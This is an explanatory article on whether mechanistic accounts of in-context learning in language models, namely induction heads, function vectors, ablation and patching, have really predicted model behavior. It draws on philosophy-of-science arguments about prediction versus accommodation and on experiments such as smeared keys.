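# Track record of mechanistic predictions about in-context learning behavior

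## In-context learning and the components said to produce it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use information in its prompt to predict or act better, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which the model continues with "Yellow". The two examples are enough for the model to name a color without being told to. If the prompt is instead "Apple → Apples, Lime → Limes, Peach →", a reasonably capable model with the same weights will answer "Peaches".

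Researchers noticed in-context learning in GPT-2, and it drew wide attention with GPT-3 in 2020. Since then, much work in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network, has gone into finding the parts of a model responsible for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, lists predicting behavior as one of the field's aims, along with evaluating and controlling it. Three of its chapters use the induction head, one component of in-context learning, as a case study. In-context learning is therefore a fair place to check whether mechanistic knowledge can be used to predict what a language model will do.

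### Two measurements under one name

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two quantities that are easy to confuse.

Few-shot accuracy is how often a model answers a new query correctly after a few worked examples in the prompt. Suppose a model answers 17 of 20 prompts like the one about corn correctly, each with its own examples and query. Its few-shot accuracy is 85%. If it answers only 2 of the same queries correctly without examples, the examples raised its accuracy by 75 percentage points. Real evaluations work the same way on a larger scale. For example, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

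Token-loss difference involves no tasks at all. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model's basic job is to assign a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Text usually gets easier to predict as it goes on, because there is more to go by. The token-loss difference captures this by comparing the 50th token of a text with the 500th. Here is an invented case with two texts:

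| | Probability given to the actual 50th token | Loss | Probability given to the actual 500th token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Text 2 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.09 | 2.41 |
| Mean | | 2.30 | | 1.90 |

The difference is about 0.4 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The Anthropic paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) introduced this measure as the "in-context learning score" and averaged it over 10,000 texts. Olsson and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order, so their scores are negative where Yin and Steinhardt's are positive. The figure of 0.4 is realistic because they found roughly that amount in trained models of many sizes, as long as the model had more than one layer. They call the choice of positions 50 and 500 somewhat arbitrary and report that other positions lead to the same conclusions.

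Few-shot accuracy depends on which tasks the experimenter picked. Token-loss difference avoids that choice, but it cannot isolate any particular behavior, and it can grow even when the model's predictions get worse. If damage to a model raises its mean early loss from 2.3 to 2.8 and its mean late loss from 1.9 to 2.1, the model predicts worse at both positions, yet its token-loss difference grows from 0.4 to 0.7. When Olsson and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time in small models, removing most of the heads that were not induction heads appeared to increase this difference. Their explanation was that context can contribute more when a model's ordinary prediction is weaker.

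A model's improvement at predicting later tokens in a text does not always track its ability to infer a task from examples, although Olsson and colleagues expected the two to correlate on average. A model can predict the 500th token of a novel better than an early one simply because the characters' names have already appeared, which has little to do with inferring a task. Yin and Steinhardt, who proposed the plainer name "token-loss difference" for the first measure to prevent confusion, found that disabling some components hurts one measure and barely affects the other. Any claim that a component "drives in-context learning" therefore needs to be checked for which measure changed.

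### Layers, heads and the residual stream

The models in question are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position in the text, and it updates these vectors in a series of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it and nothing gets overwritten by default, so the state at one position after layer $\ell$ is

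$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of a block called the MLP, which works on each position separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th attention head in that layer. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary (a logit), and the logits into probabilities.

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions, which is why nearly all the work on in-context learning concerns them. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head puts on that position; the weights sum to 1. The head then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues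 stress that *where* a head gets its information and *what* it does with it are separable, and the tests below check them separately. There are many heads to check. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 448 (28 layers of 16), and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 5,120.

### How an induction head copies

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in December 2021, in tiny transformers with attention heads but no MLPs. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head makes "B" more likely. This takes two heads, which together form a circuit, a set of components that jointly carry out an identifiable computation.

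Suppose token A is at position 7, token B is at position 8, and A appears again at position 31. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At position 8, it attends to position 7 and adds information to the residual stream that amounts to "the token before this one was A". At position 31, an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the information the previous-token head added, so the key at position 8 matches. The induction head attends to position 8, reads the identity of the token there, and adds a vector at position 31 that raises the logit of B.

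An ordinary transformer needs two layers for this because the attention score between position 31 and position 8 depends only on what those two positions hold at that moment. Before any attention has happened, position 8 holds B and no information about the A before it. A first-layer head could find B by looking for B, but nothing at position 31 yet indicates that B is the token to look for. An earlier head therefore has to copy information about A to position 8. One-layer models copy more crudely, with heads that raise the probability of an earlier token if training statistics suggest that it could plausibly follow the current one. The two-layer circuit does not use these statistics, and Elhage and colleagues showed it working on strings of random tokens, which resemble nothing in the training data.

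If this account is right, the part of an induction head's weights that does the matching should favor identical tokens, and the part that writes the output should make the token it picked up more likely. Elhage and colleagues computed a summary statistic for each property, and their induction heads scored at the extreme on both. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, found a less complete fit in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published alongside their paper. Scherlis replaced the real attention of each head in two-layer models with an idealized version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss survived. For the previous-token head, 99% did. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches, otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. About a quarter of the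 induction head's contribution therefore remained unexplained, even in a two-layer model.

In large models nobody can read the circuit off the weights so easily, and Olsson and colleagues switched to a definition by behavior. They count a head as an induction head if it does two things on repeated random tokens: it attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises that token's logit (copying). The prefix-matching score puts a number on the attention half. In Yin and Steinhardt's version, the experimenter draws 50 random tokens $r_1 \dots r_{50}$, repeats them as $r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$, and adds up the attention that the head places on the right spot:

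$$S_I(a, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Here $a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$ is the weight that head $a$ puts on token $r_{i+1}$ when the model processes the second copy of token $r_i$. Averaging over 1,000 random sequences and dividing by the total attention gives a value between 0 and 1. A head that always puts 80% of its weight on $r_{i+1}$ scores 0.8.

A high prefix-matching score shows where a head attends but not what it writes. In a 13-billion-parameter model studied by Olsson and colleagues, one head scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying (on a scale from −1 to 1). On real text, it helped with translation. The scores are also continuous, with no natural cut-off. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads in each model, about 3 heads in the smallest GPT-2 and about 20 in a 7-billion-parameter model.

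Induction heads are defined by their behavior, including continuing repeated random strings, so observing that they do this is not an empirical finding. Claims about what else they do are empirical. The boldest, that they might account for most in-context learning in large models, came from Olsson and colleagues in March 2022.

### Function vectors

Copying alone does not explain how a model answers "Yellow" to "Corn", since "Yellow" appears nowhere in the prompt. In 2023 two groups independently found what looks closer to a representation of the task itself, a vector inside the model that makes it perform the task when no examples are present.

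Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started with a crude experiment. They averaged GPT-J's residual stream at the last token over many prompts with antonym examples, then added that average at layer 12 while the model processed a single new word with no examples. GPT-J produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a cleaner vector they traced which heads carry the task:

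1. For one task, collect prompts with worked examples that the model answers correctly. For each head, average its output at the last token over these prompts. Call the average $\bar a^t$.
2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might sit next to "tall" and no consistent relation remains.
3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt while replacing one head's output with $\bar a^t$, and record how much the probability of the correct answer goes up.
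4. Repeat for every head, average over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest gains. Todd and colleagues kept 10 in GPT-J and 100 in the largest Llama 2.
5. Add up the average outputs of those heads for the task. The sum is the function vector.

The gain in step 3 is the function-vector score. With $f(\tilde p)[y]$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y$ on a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$, it is

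$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

If replacing a head's output raises the probability of "cold" after shuffled examples from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Heads that score high are called function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt average the score over 37 tasks, which favors heads that help on many tasks. A head that adds 0.37 on one task and nothing on the other 36 averages only 0.01. Most heads score about zero, and *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports a histogram with a peak there and a long tail to the right.

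Todd and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, roughly a third of the way through the model's layers. On six simple tasks with no examples in the prompt, GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's effect, because the main test used only queries that the model could already answer with ten examples, so they are best read as the share of the model's few-shot ability that the vector recovers. The effect drops sharply when the vector is added at a late layer. Todd and colleagues take this to mean that the vector triggers computation in later layers and does not itself contain the answer.

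Shuffling is an imperfect corruption. GPT-J still got 39.1% right on shuffled prompts with no vector added, presumably because a list of French words reveals a lot about the task even when each is paired with the wrong English word. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), which applies the same method to prompts that pair images with text, addresses this by including each of its four relations (above, below, left of, right of) exactly once in the corrupted prompt, so that no relation has an advantage.

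Hendel and colleagues derived their version, which they named a task vector, differently. They gave the model the examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the entire residual stream at the final arrow at some middle layer. Then they ran the model on only the real query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's state at that layer with the saved one. This method does not single out any attention head. Over 18 tasks, it preserved about 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy, against 10–20% for the query with neither examples nor the vector. When the prompt contained examples of "next letter" but the injected vector was for "make uppercase", the model followed the vector 77% of the time. The tasks were simple, with one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues say they do not explain how the model builds or uses the vector.

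The two constructions are similar, but a result about one does not necessarily hold for the other. Todd and colleagues add a sum of selected head outputs to the existing state at a position, whereas Hendel and colleagues replace that state entirely. Neither vector is necessarily a format-independent representation of the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* ranked heads separately by causal effect and by how stable their representations are across prompt formats, and found almost no overlap between the top 20 heads on each list.

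### Ablation, patching and steering

Function vectors already involve most of the interventions that researchers use to test such claims.

Ablation disables a component to see what changes. Olsson and colleagues used zero ablation, which replaces a head's output with zeros. They mostly froze the other heads' attention patterns at their normal values, so the ablation affected later layers only by removing the information the head would have written. But zero is an unusual output for a head, so a model's behavior may change because of the unusual value rather than because the model lost information it needed. Mean ablation instead substitutes the head's average output, which is more typical of what later layers receive. Yin and Steinhardt preferred mean ablation, and got similar results when they used zeros or the output of another randomly chosen head.

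Disabling induction heads is weak evidence without a random-head control. Suppose that disabling the 20 strongest induction heads cuts few-shot accuracy from 80% to 60%, while disabling 20 random heads cuts it to 62%. Only 2 points of the drop are then specific to induction. Disabling heads can also understate their importance. Olsson and colleagues point out that in models with MLPs, a later block may draw on two heads and work tolerably with either one, so removing just one makes that head look useless.

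Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. The function-vector score is a patching measurement because it puts a head's average output on good prompts into a run on a bad one. Patching tests whether a component's output is enough to restore the right answer, whereas ablation tests whether the model can do without the component. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) says the method can be applied to a layer, a position or a single head. The choice of position matters a lot, and the paper looks for one type of head at the last item of each example and another at the end of the whole prompt.

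Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the model's internal state to push its behavior in one direction, usually in ordinary text rather than in prompts designed for an experiment. Injecting a function vector is a special case. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J sentence openings such as 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of x. The correct antonym appeared within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. Some other effects were less precise. The English-to-French vector came from examples that translated single words, but in ordinary text it sometimes led GPT-J to translate the word and then the whole sentence.

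## When an explanation counts as a prediction

Suppose a researcher disables a model's 20 strongest induction heads and few-shot accuracy drops from 80% to 55%. She may have written down the day before that it would fall by about 25 points, or she may have seen the drop first and then explained it. The published paper can look identical in both cases. Philosophers of science say a theory predicts a result if nobody used the result to build the theory, and accommodates it if someone built or adjusted the theory to fit it. They have disagreed since the 1840s about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for accommodating it.

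Under a strict definition of prediction, the theory must come before the result. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) describes how most philosophers have moved to a looser definition, under which a long-known fact still counts as predicted if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. The looser definition is much harder to apply, because it depends on what the theorist had in mind rather than on dates that anyone can check.

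### The argument from overfitting

William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that makes the idea more precise. Someone tosses a coin 99 times and gets an irregular sequence of heads and tails. One person watches all 99 tosses and then recites them, adding "heads" for the 100th. Another person writes down the same 100 outcomes before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both have the same theory and the same evidence, yet almost anyone would trust the second person more about toss 100. The first person's list would have matched the 99 tosses however they landed, but the second person had only about a 1 in $6 \times 10^{29}$ chance of guessing them all, so it is far more likely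 that the second person has some reliable method.

Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The two people then seem about equally believable on the next toss, because anyone can see the pattern. Believability depends on evidence that something connects the results, and a correct forecast is one way to get that evidence.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, rest the case on a more ordinary problem. Measurements contain noise. Given 20 points on a scatter plot, one can nearly always find a polynomial that passes through every one of them, but the curve then follows the errors too and will probably miss the 21st point. The Akaike information criterion, a standard formula that Sober and his coauthors use, puts a price on this. For a model with $k$ adjustable parameters and maximum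 likelihood $L$ (the highest probability it can give to the data), the score is

$$\ln L - k$$

Suppose a straight line ($k = 2$) reaches a log-likelihood of −14 and a sixth-degree polynomial ($k = 7$) reaches −11. The polynomial fits better, but subtracting $k$ gives it a score of −18 against the line's −16, so the line should predict new data better. Douglas and Magnus explain that a theorist who overfits will forecast badly. A successful forecast, unlike a close fit to old data, is therefore a sign that the theorist did not overfit.

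### The reply that dates do not matter

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for believing it, and that this reason is what strengthens the hypothesis. On this view, only the theory's logical relation to the evidence and any independent support for it matter, not when it was proposed.

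Some accommodations are plainly good evidence. In Deborah Mayo's example, you compute a class's average SAT score from the students' scores, so the hypothesis about the average fits the data by design and is also certainly true. Hitchcock and Sober describe a similar case, in which a woman measures her desk with a tape and concludes that it is about 150 centimeters wide. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when the methods behind it fail to guard against overfitting.

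This is right, but it helps only a reader who can see how the theorist arrived at the theory. Mayo also discusses a study that compared a large number of infant training experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. With that many pairs, some will correlate by chance, and a reader who saw only the strongest correlation could not tell how many weaker ones the study had also found. The same thing can happen with attention heads. If a test wrongly flags a useless head 5% of the time, running it on all 448 heads of GPT-J will flag about 22 useless heads, and a motivated researcher can think of an explanation for the best of them. The date of a claim is therefore useful evidence about a search the reader cannot inspect. Douglas and Magnus defend prediction on similar grounds. They argue that its advantage might shrink for someone with perfect information,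 but no scientist has it.

John Worrall's version of the argument is about adjustable numbers. The wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists compute it from the pattern of light and dark fringes in an experiment. The pattern supports that wavelength if you already accept the theory, but it gives almost no support to the theory itself. A function vector also has adjustable numbers, including how many heads to sum and at which layer to add the result. If a researcher picks the numbers that give the highest accuracy, that accuracy supports the recipe for that model, but it is much weaker evidence that the recipe would work elsewhere.

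### Order in interpretability papers

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve other practical goals. They describe how researchers find circuits: they choose a task, find the components that affect it, guess what each one does, test the guess with an experiment, and revise. Researchers repeat this cycle several times before they are satisfied, and their papers usually present only the final description. So the order in which a paper presents a hypothesis and its confirmation isn't evidence of which came first.

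*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, lists five predictions for larger models and already reports results for four of them. McCann may well have made the predictions before running the tests, but the list doesn't establish this. One prediction is also marked as confirmed on indirect evidence. The prediction is that a steering vector from one model will work in another after a suitable rotation, but the evidence is that three vectors transferred badly without the rotation.

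In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they call prediction "the strongest form of evaluation". They argue that a benchmark summarizes what a model has already done, whereas a prediction from the mechanism can turn out wrong and so tests whether researchers understand the model. In their hypothetical example, a researcher who notices that a translation model's internal representations of gender and profession overlap could build a test set for gender bias before anyone has seen the model make a biased translation. They add that such an argument is only as predictive as the geometric quantity the researcher commits to.

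They also rate four families of methods against the three standards, and no family meets all of them. On prediction, sparse autoencoders (networks that break a model's internal state into a few active features) and probing (training a classifier to read a concept from that state) get a "maybe". Attention maps and concept bottleneck models, which route their decisions through concepts labeled by humans, fail. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments and are less well supported than the argument for prediction. The list also leaves out ablation and activation patching, on which most claims about induction heads rest.

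### Thresholds fixed before analysis

Preregistration means recording a hypothesis and an analysis plan, with a date, before looking at the data. McCann uses the word for four numerical thresholds, each meant to catch a different way an account of a model could fail. The model is tiny, with two layers and 104,448 parameters. It reads strings of three kinds of brackets and, at each position, outputs the bracket's type, the nesting depth, and whether the string is still valid.

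| What the account must match | Threshold | Model the account came from | Four other training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (divergence from the right answers) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174, a near miss | three pass, one at 0.00019 |
| Weights (largest mean squared error after alignment) | below 0.001 | 0, by construction | 0.26 to 0.30, all fail |
| Effects of patching one component (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996, by construction | 0.52 to 0.69, all fail |
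| Effects of ablating one component (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997, by construction | same measurement as the row above |

Three of the four results on the original model do not count as tests because they could not have failed, as McCann acknowledges. The account of the model was the trained model itself with a role assigned to each part, so its weights could not differ from the model's. The predicted effects came from integrated gradients, a method whose output is mathematically guaranteed to equal the effect of mean ablation, apart from a small numerical error. Only the comparison of outputs could have failed, and it did, by a factor of 1.74.

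The last column is more informative. McCann trained four more copies from different random starting weights, keeping the input and output weights the same, and used the first model to forecast how much each component would matter in the copies. The forecasts correlated with the measurements at 0.52 to 0.69, well short of the 0.99 threshold recorded beforehand. Someone choosing a standard afterwards might have called 0.69 decent agreement.

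The thresholds did not change, but other parts of the plan did. McCann planned to forecast component effects with attribution patching, an approximation that takes less compute. The correlation between its forecasts and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five training runs, and McCann replaced it with integrated gradients. The outputs test used 10 million samples instead of the planned 100 million, and the account of the model came from its own weights instead of a program written in advance. McCann discloses all these changes, yet describes a change to the training penalty as the project's only deviation from the plan. Preset thresholds are much less of a safeguard if the method for reaching them can still change.

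The failures led McCann to a new hypothesis, that separately trained models hold the same information in randomly rotated coordinates. For the small model this was an accommodation. It also has a numerical consequence, because a random rotation $R$ in $d$ dimensions should lie at a predictable distance from $I$, the matrix that rotates nothing:

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F \approx \sqrt{2d}$$

Pythia-70m, an open language model with about 70 million parameters, has $d = 512$, which gives a predicted distance of 32.00. The measured average across nine separately trained versions was 31.99. The prediction involved no fitting, and the models were new. Some non-random rotations would give the same distance, so McCann also compared the rotations' eigenvalues with those of random ones and found no detectable difference. The four thresholds do not cover this part of the work. For in-context learning,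 the hypothesis also implies that function vectors should transfer badly between separately trained models, but McCann did not test this prediction.

### Assumptions behind a causal claim

A threshold can show that a prediction failed without showing why. Suppose a researcher predicts that disabling an attention head will hurt accuracy, and accuracy does not change. Perhaps the head is unimportant, or perhaps another head compensated for its loss. Unless the researcher stated beforehand that she assumed there was no backup, she can always defend her explanation by proposing one.

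Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that any interpretability paper with a causal claim should disclose assumptions like this one. They ask authors to state in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching they name three assumptions, none of which a large patching effect establishes: the components found account for every causal pathway, patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the chosen metric captures the behavior of interest.

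They audited ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None had a full falsifiability test by their criteria, though three had a partial one. They chose the ten papers deliberately, and a single coder assessed them. Two coders also found no such section in a further sample of 30 papers, but they worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which would be unlikely to show a section in the body of a paper. The result for the ten is therefore better evidence. The recommendation is sensible whatever the true rate is, because a forecast is harder to defend after it fails if its assumptions were stated with it.

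### Five questions for a claimed prediction

These arguments suggest five questions to ask of any claim that knowledge of a mechanism predicted a model's behavior.

1. Did the researchers fix the claim before they saw the result? A dated document is the best evidence. A paper that presents the claim and the result together is no evidence either way.
2. Does the claim follow from the mechanism or from a fitted curve? A curve through earlier measurements may forecast very well, but its success is evidence for the curve. The mechanism gets credit only for what it implies without the fit.
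3. Does the claim give a direction or a magnitude? "Accuracy will fall" has a good chance of being right by luck, whereas "accuracy will fall by 20 to 25 points" has much less.
4. Did anyone test the claim on models or tasks that played no part in building it? Some experiments do this directly, by scoring forecasts on inputs that the forecaster has not seen.
5. Does the claim beat a behavioral baseline, meaning a forecast made from inputs and outputs alone? If people who never looked inside the model forecast equally well, the knowledge of its internals added nothing to the forecast.

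Here is an invented claim to test them on. A language model reads a list of 40 made-up product codes, each followed by a color, as in "KV 31 green". Each code consists of two tokens, a pair of letters and a number. One code then appears again, and the model has to supply its color. The model gets 96% right when no two codes share a token. A researcher claims that it will make many more mistakes if the codes come in groups of four that share a number (KV 31, TB 31, QM 31, ZD 31) but have different colors. She reasons that when the model reaches the final "31", an induction head finds four earlier matches, splits its attention among them, and promotes four colors about equally.

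If a researcher noticed a model's mistakes first and thought of induction heads afterwards, her claim is an accommodation, though it may still be true. She can turn it into a prediction by sending it to a colleague before testing it on a model she has not tried.

The direction of the effect follows from the mechanism, but its size does not. If the model relied only on induction heads, it would guess among four colors and get about 25% right. However, other heads may read the whole code, and Scherlis's replication showed that simple matching does not fully describe even an induction head in a two-layer model. The account is therefore compatible with almost any accuracy between 25% and 96%. If she forecasts 71% by fitting a line to results from three smaller models, she should say that the number comes from that fit.

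New models and tasks provide a better test of the claim. Researchers worked out the induction-head account largely on small models and repeated random tokens, so product codes in a larger model are a fair test of it. The test would be less fair if the researcher had chosen groups of four after seeing that groups of two had no effect in the same model.

She is most likely to lose to the behavioral baseline. Her colleague knows nothing about attention heads but does know that language models mix up similar strings. After trying a few shorter lists, he forecasts 75%. If the result is 74%, his forecast is closer than her 71%, and he made it without examining the model's internals. To do better than him, she needs a case where the mechanism implies something that surface similarity does not. Suppose the codes share their letters instead (KV 31, KV 58, KV 07, KV 92) and all 40 numbers differ. These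 codes look as similar as the others, so her colleague has good reason to forecast 75% again. But the current token is now a number that occurs only once earlier in the list, so an induction head finds a single match and accuracy should stay near 96%. If the result is 95%, she has predicted something he had no reason to expect.

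## Giving a one-layer model the ability to copy patterns

Olsson and colleagues based their claim about induction heads on 34 transformers, each saved at many points during training. The smallest had one layer, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In the models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference started below 0.15 nats, rose to about 0.4 early in training (between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens), and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their token-loss difference never rose much.

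Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change. It is large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall training loss, which averages over so many tokens that learning a skill like arithmetic would barely change it. According to their methods section, the phase change happens somewhat earlier in the small models, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

A coincidence in time is weak evidence of a cause. Perhaps layers first learn to use each other's output early in training, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that help with late tokens. The timing is also imprecise in the larger models, because Olsson and colleagues saved them only each time the number of training steps doubled. Four of the six have snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the window. The match is much more convincing in the small models, which have 200 snapshots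 each. It also held when Olsson and colleagues retrained the small models on a different dataset that contained only books.

### The smeared-key experiment

One-layer models differ from deeper ones in many ways, so their failure to improve doesn't show much either. But under the induction-head account, they fail specifically because one ordinary layer cannot match on the previous token. Elhage and colleagues had already reported that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

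Later work supports this premise. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) used a model with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs, because the copying task does not need them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) cites a proof that a one-layer, single-head transformer cannot do the equivalent task unless its internal vectors are exponentially larger than those of a two-layer model. The proof does not rule out a one-layer model entirely, but the vectors it would need are impractically large.

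If the missing layer is the only obstacle, removing the obstacle should produce the phase change in a one-layer model. Olsson and colleagues did this with a small change to the keys, which they call "smeared keys":

$$\tilde k_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Here the new key $\tilde k_j^h$ is a blend of $k_j^h$, the key that head $h$ would normally compute at position $j$, and $k_{j-1}^h$, its key at the previous position. The function $\sigma$ maps $\alpha^h$, a single number learned in training for each head, to the range from 0 to 1. The head works as usual if $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is 1, and looks for positions by the token that came before them if it is 0. The first token keeps its own key because no token comes before it.

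In the earlier example, A is at position 7, B is at position 8 and A appears again at position 31. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A's query scores 10 against A's key and 0 against every other key, and that the head has learned $\sigma(\alpha^h) = 0.3$.

| Position | Blended key | Score against the query from position 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.3 of A, 0.7 of the token before it | 3 |
| 8 | 0.3 of B, 0.7 of A | 7 |
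| 31 | 0.3 of A, 0.7 of the token before it | 3 |
| all others | no A | 0 |

Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so position 8 gets about 94% of the weight. The formula doesn't change the information the head reads from position 8, so the head still reads B and can promote it using a single layer, which used to take two. With ordinary keys, the same head would have attended to the two A's instead of B.

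Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads are the main mechanism, the phase change should appear in one-layer models with smeared keys and might come earlier in deeper ones. If induction heads are one of several major mechanisms, some of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fit the first hypothesis. With smeared keys, the one-layer model went through the phase change, unlike its ordinary control, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than its control.

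The paper is inconsistent about how many models this covers. The main text says that in-context learning formed earlier in "two-layer and larger models", but the methods section says that Olsson and colleagues present smeared-key models with only one and two layers. The methods section is very probably right, because the total of 34 models equals 12 small models, the same 12 trained on the books-only dataset, six large ones, and two smeared-key models with a control each. If so, the evidence for "earlier" comes from one pair of two-layer models, with one training run each.

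The experiment shows that a one-layer model improves once it can match on the previous token, but it doesn't quite show that the model uses this ability only for copying. For instance, a head with smeared keys could learn to look for any word that follows "Mr", whether or not the current token is "Mr". Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms.

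### Disabling heads in the small models

Ablation tests the same claim by removing attention heads instead of adding the ability to copy patterns. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations at many points in training. In the small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

Ablation is unusually trustworthy in these models because, without MLPs, the logits are close to a simple sum of one term for each head and one term that depends only on the current token. Anything the model gains from earlier context therefore has to come from the heads. MLPs break this sum, so Olsson and colleagues treat the ablations of small models with MLPs as only suggestive.

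Olsson and colleagues also checked whether disabling an induction head undoes the phase change. For 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, they recorded how much the model's loss changed over the phase change, and then how much it changed when they disabled a head. For induction heads, the two sets of changes tended to go in opposite directions, as expected if those heads caused the improvement. In the six-layer attention-only model, however, disabling a head that formed late in training and was not an induction head also appeared to reverse the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, disabling one of the induction heads moved the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from what they expected. They list both exceptions as unexplained.

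They ran no ablations on the large models because of the compute required. A bigger model has more heads to disable, and each test takes longer, so the total compute grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. Ablating their 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 10,000 times as much compute as ablating their 13-million-parameter one.

The paper grades its own evidence, which is a good habit and a rare one. These are the grades for the strong claim, that induction heads account for most of the token-loss difference:

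| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form in the same window | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | None |
| Strongest evidence overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "weak" rating for smeared keys in large models seems generous, since nobody trained a large model with them. The "medium" rating for large models rests on correlation, and later experiments on larger models tested the strong claim more directly.

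### The unexplained 0.4 nats

After the phase change, the token-loss difference is about the same in every model. It ends up near 0.4 nats in both the two-layer models, which have 24 attention heads, and the largest model, which has 1,600. Training for longer makes no difference either. Olsson and colleagues had expected the measure to improve with model size, as most things in machine learning do.

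The induction-head account doesn't predict this. It does explain why the difference should be positive, because a longer text contains more earlier passages to copy from, but it doesn't specify how much copying should help. If a large model's heads can also match loosely similar passages, as Olsson and colleagues suspect, one might expect them to help more.

Large models predict better than small models at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, large and small models improve by roughly the same amount, which explains part of the puzzle. The same 0.4 nats also changes probabilities differently depending on the starting loss. When average loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6, the typical probability of the right token rises from 5% to 7.4%. When it falls from 2.3 to 1.9, the probability rises from 10% to 15%. Olsson and colleagues think loss is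 harder to reduce once it is already low, so a large model may need more mechanisms to gain the same amount. They have no explanation for why greater ability and greater difficulty should cancel out so closely.

The argument relies on the similarity between small and large models as evidence that they share a mechanism. They may, but the total amount of in-context learning could also be constant if induction heads supplied all of it in a small model and half of it in a large one.

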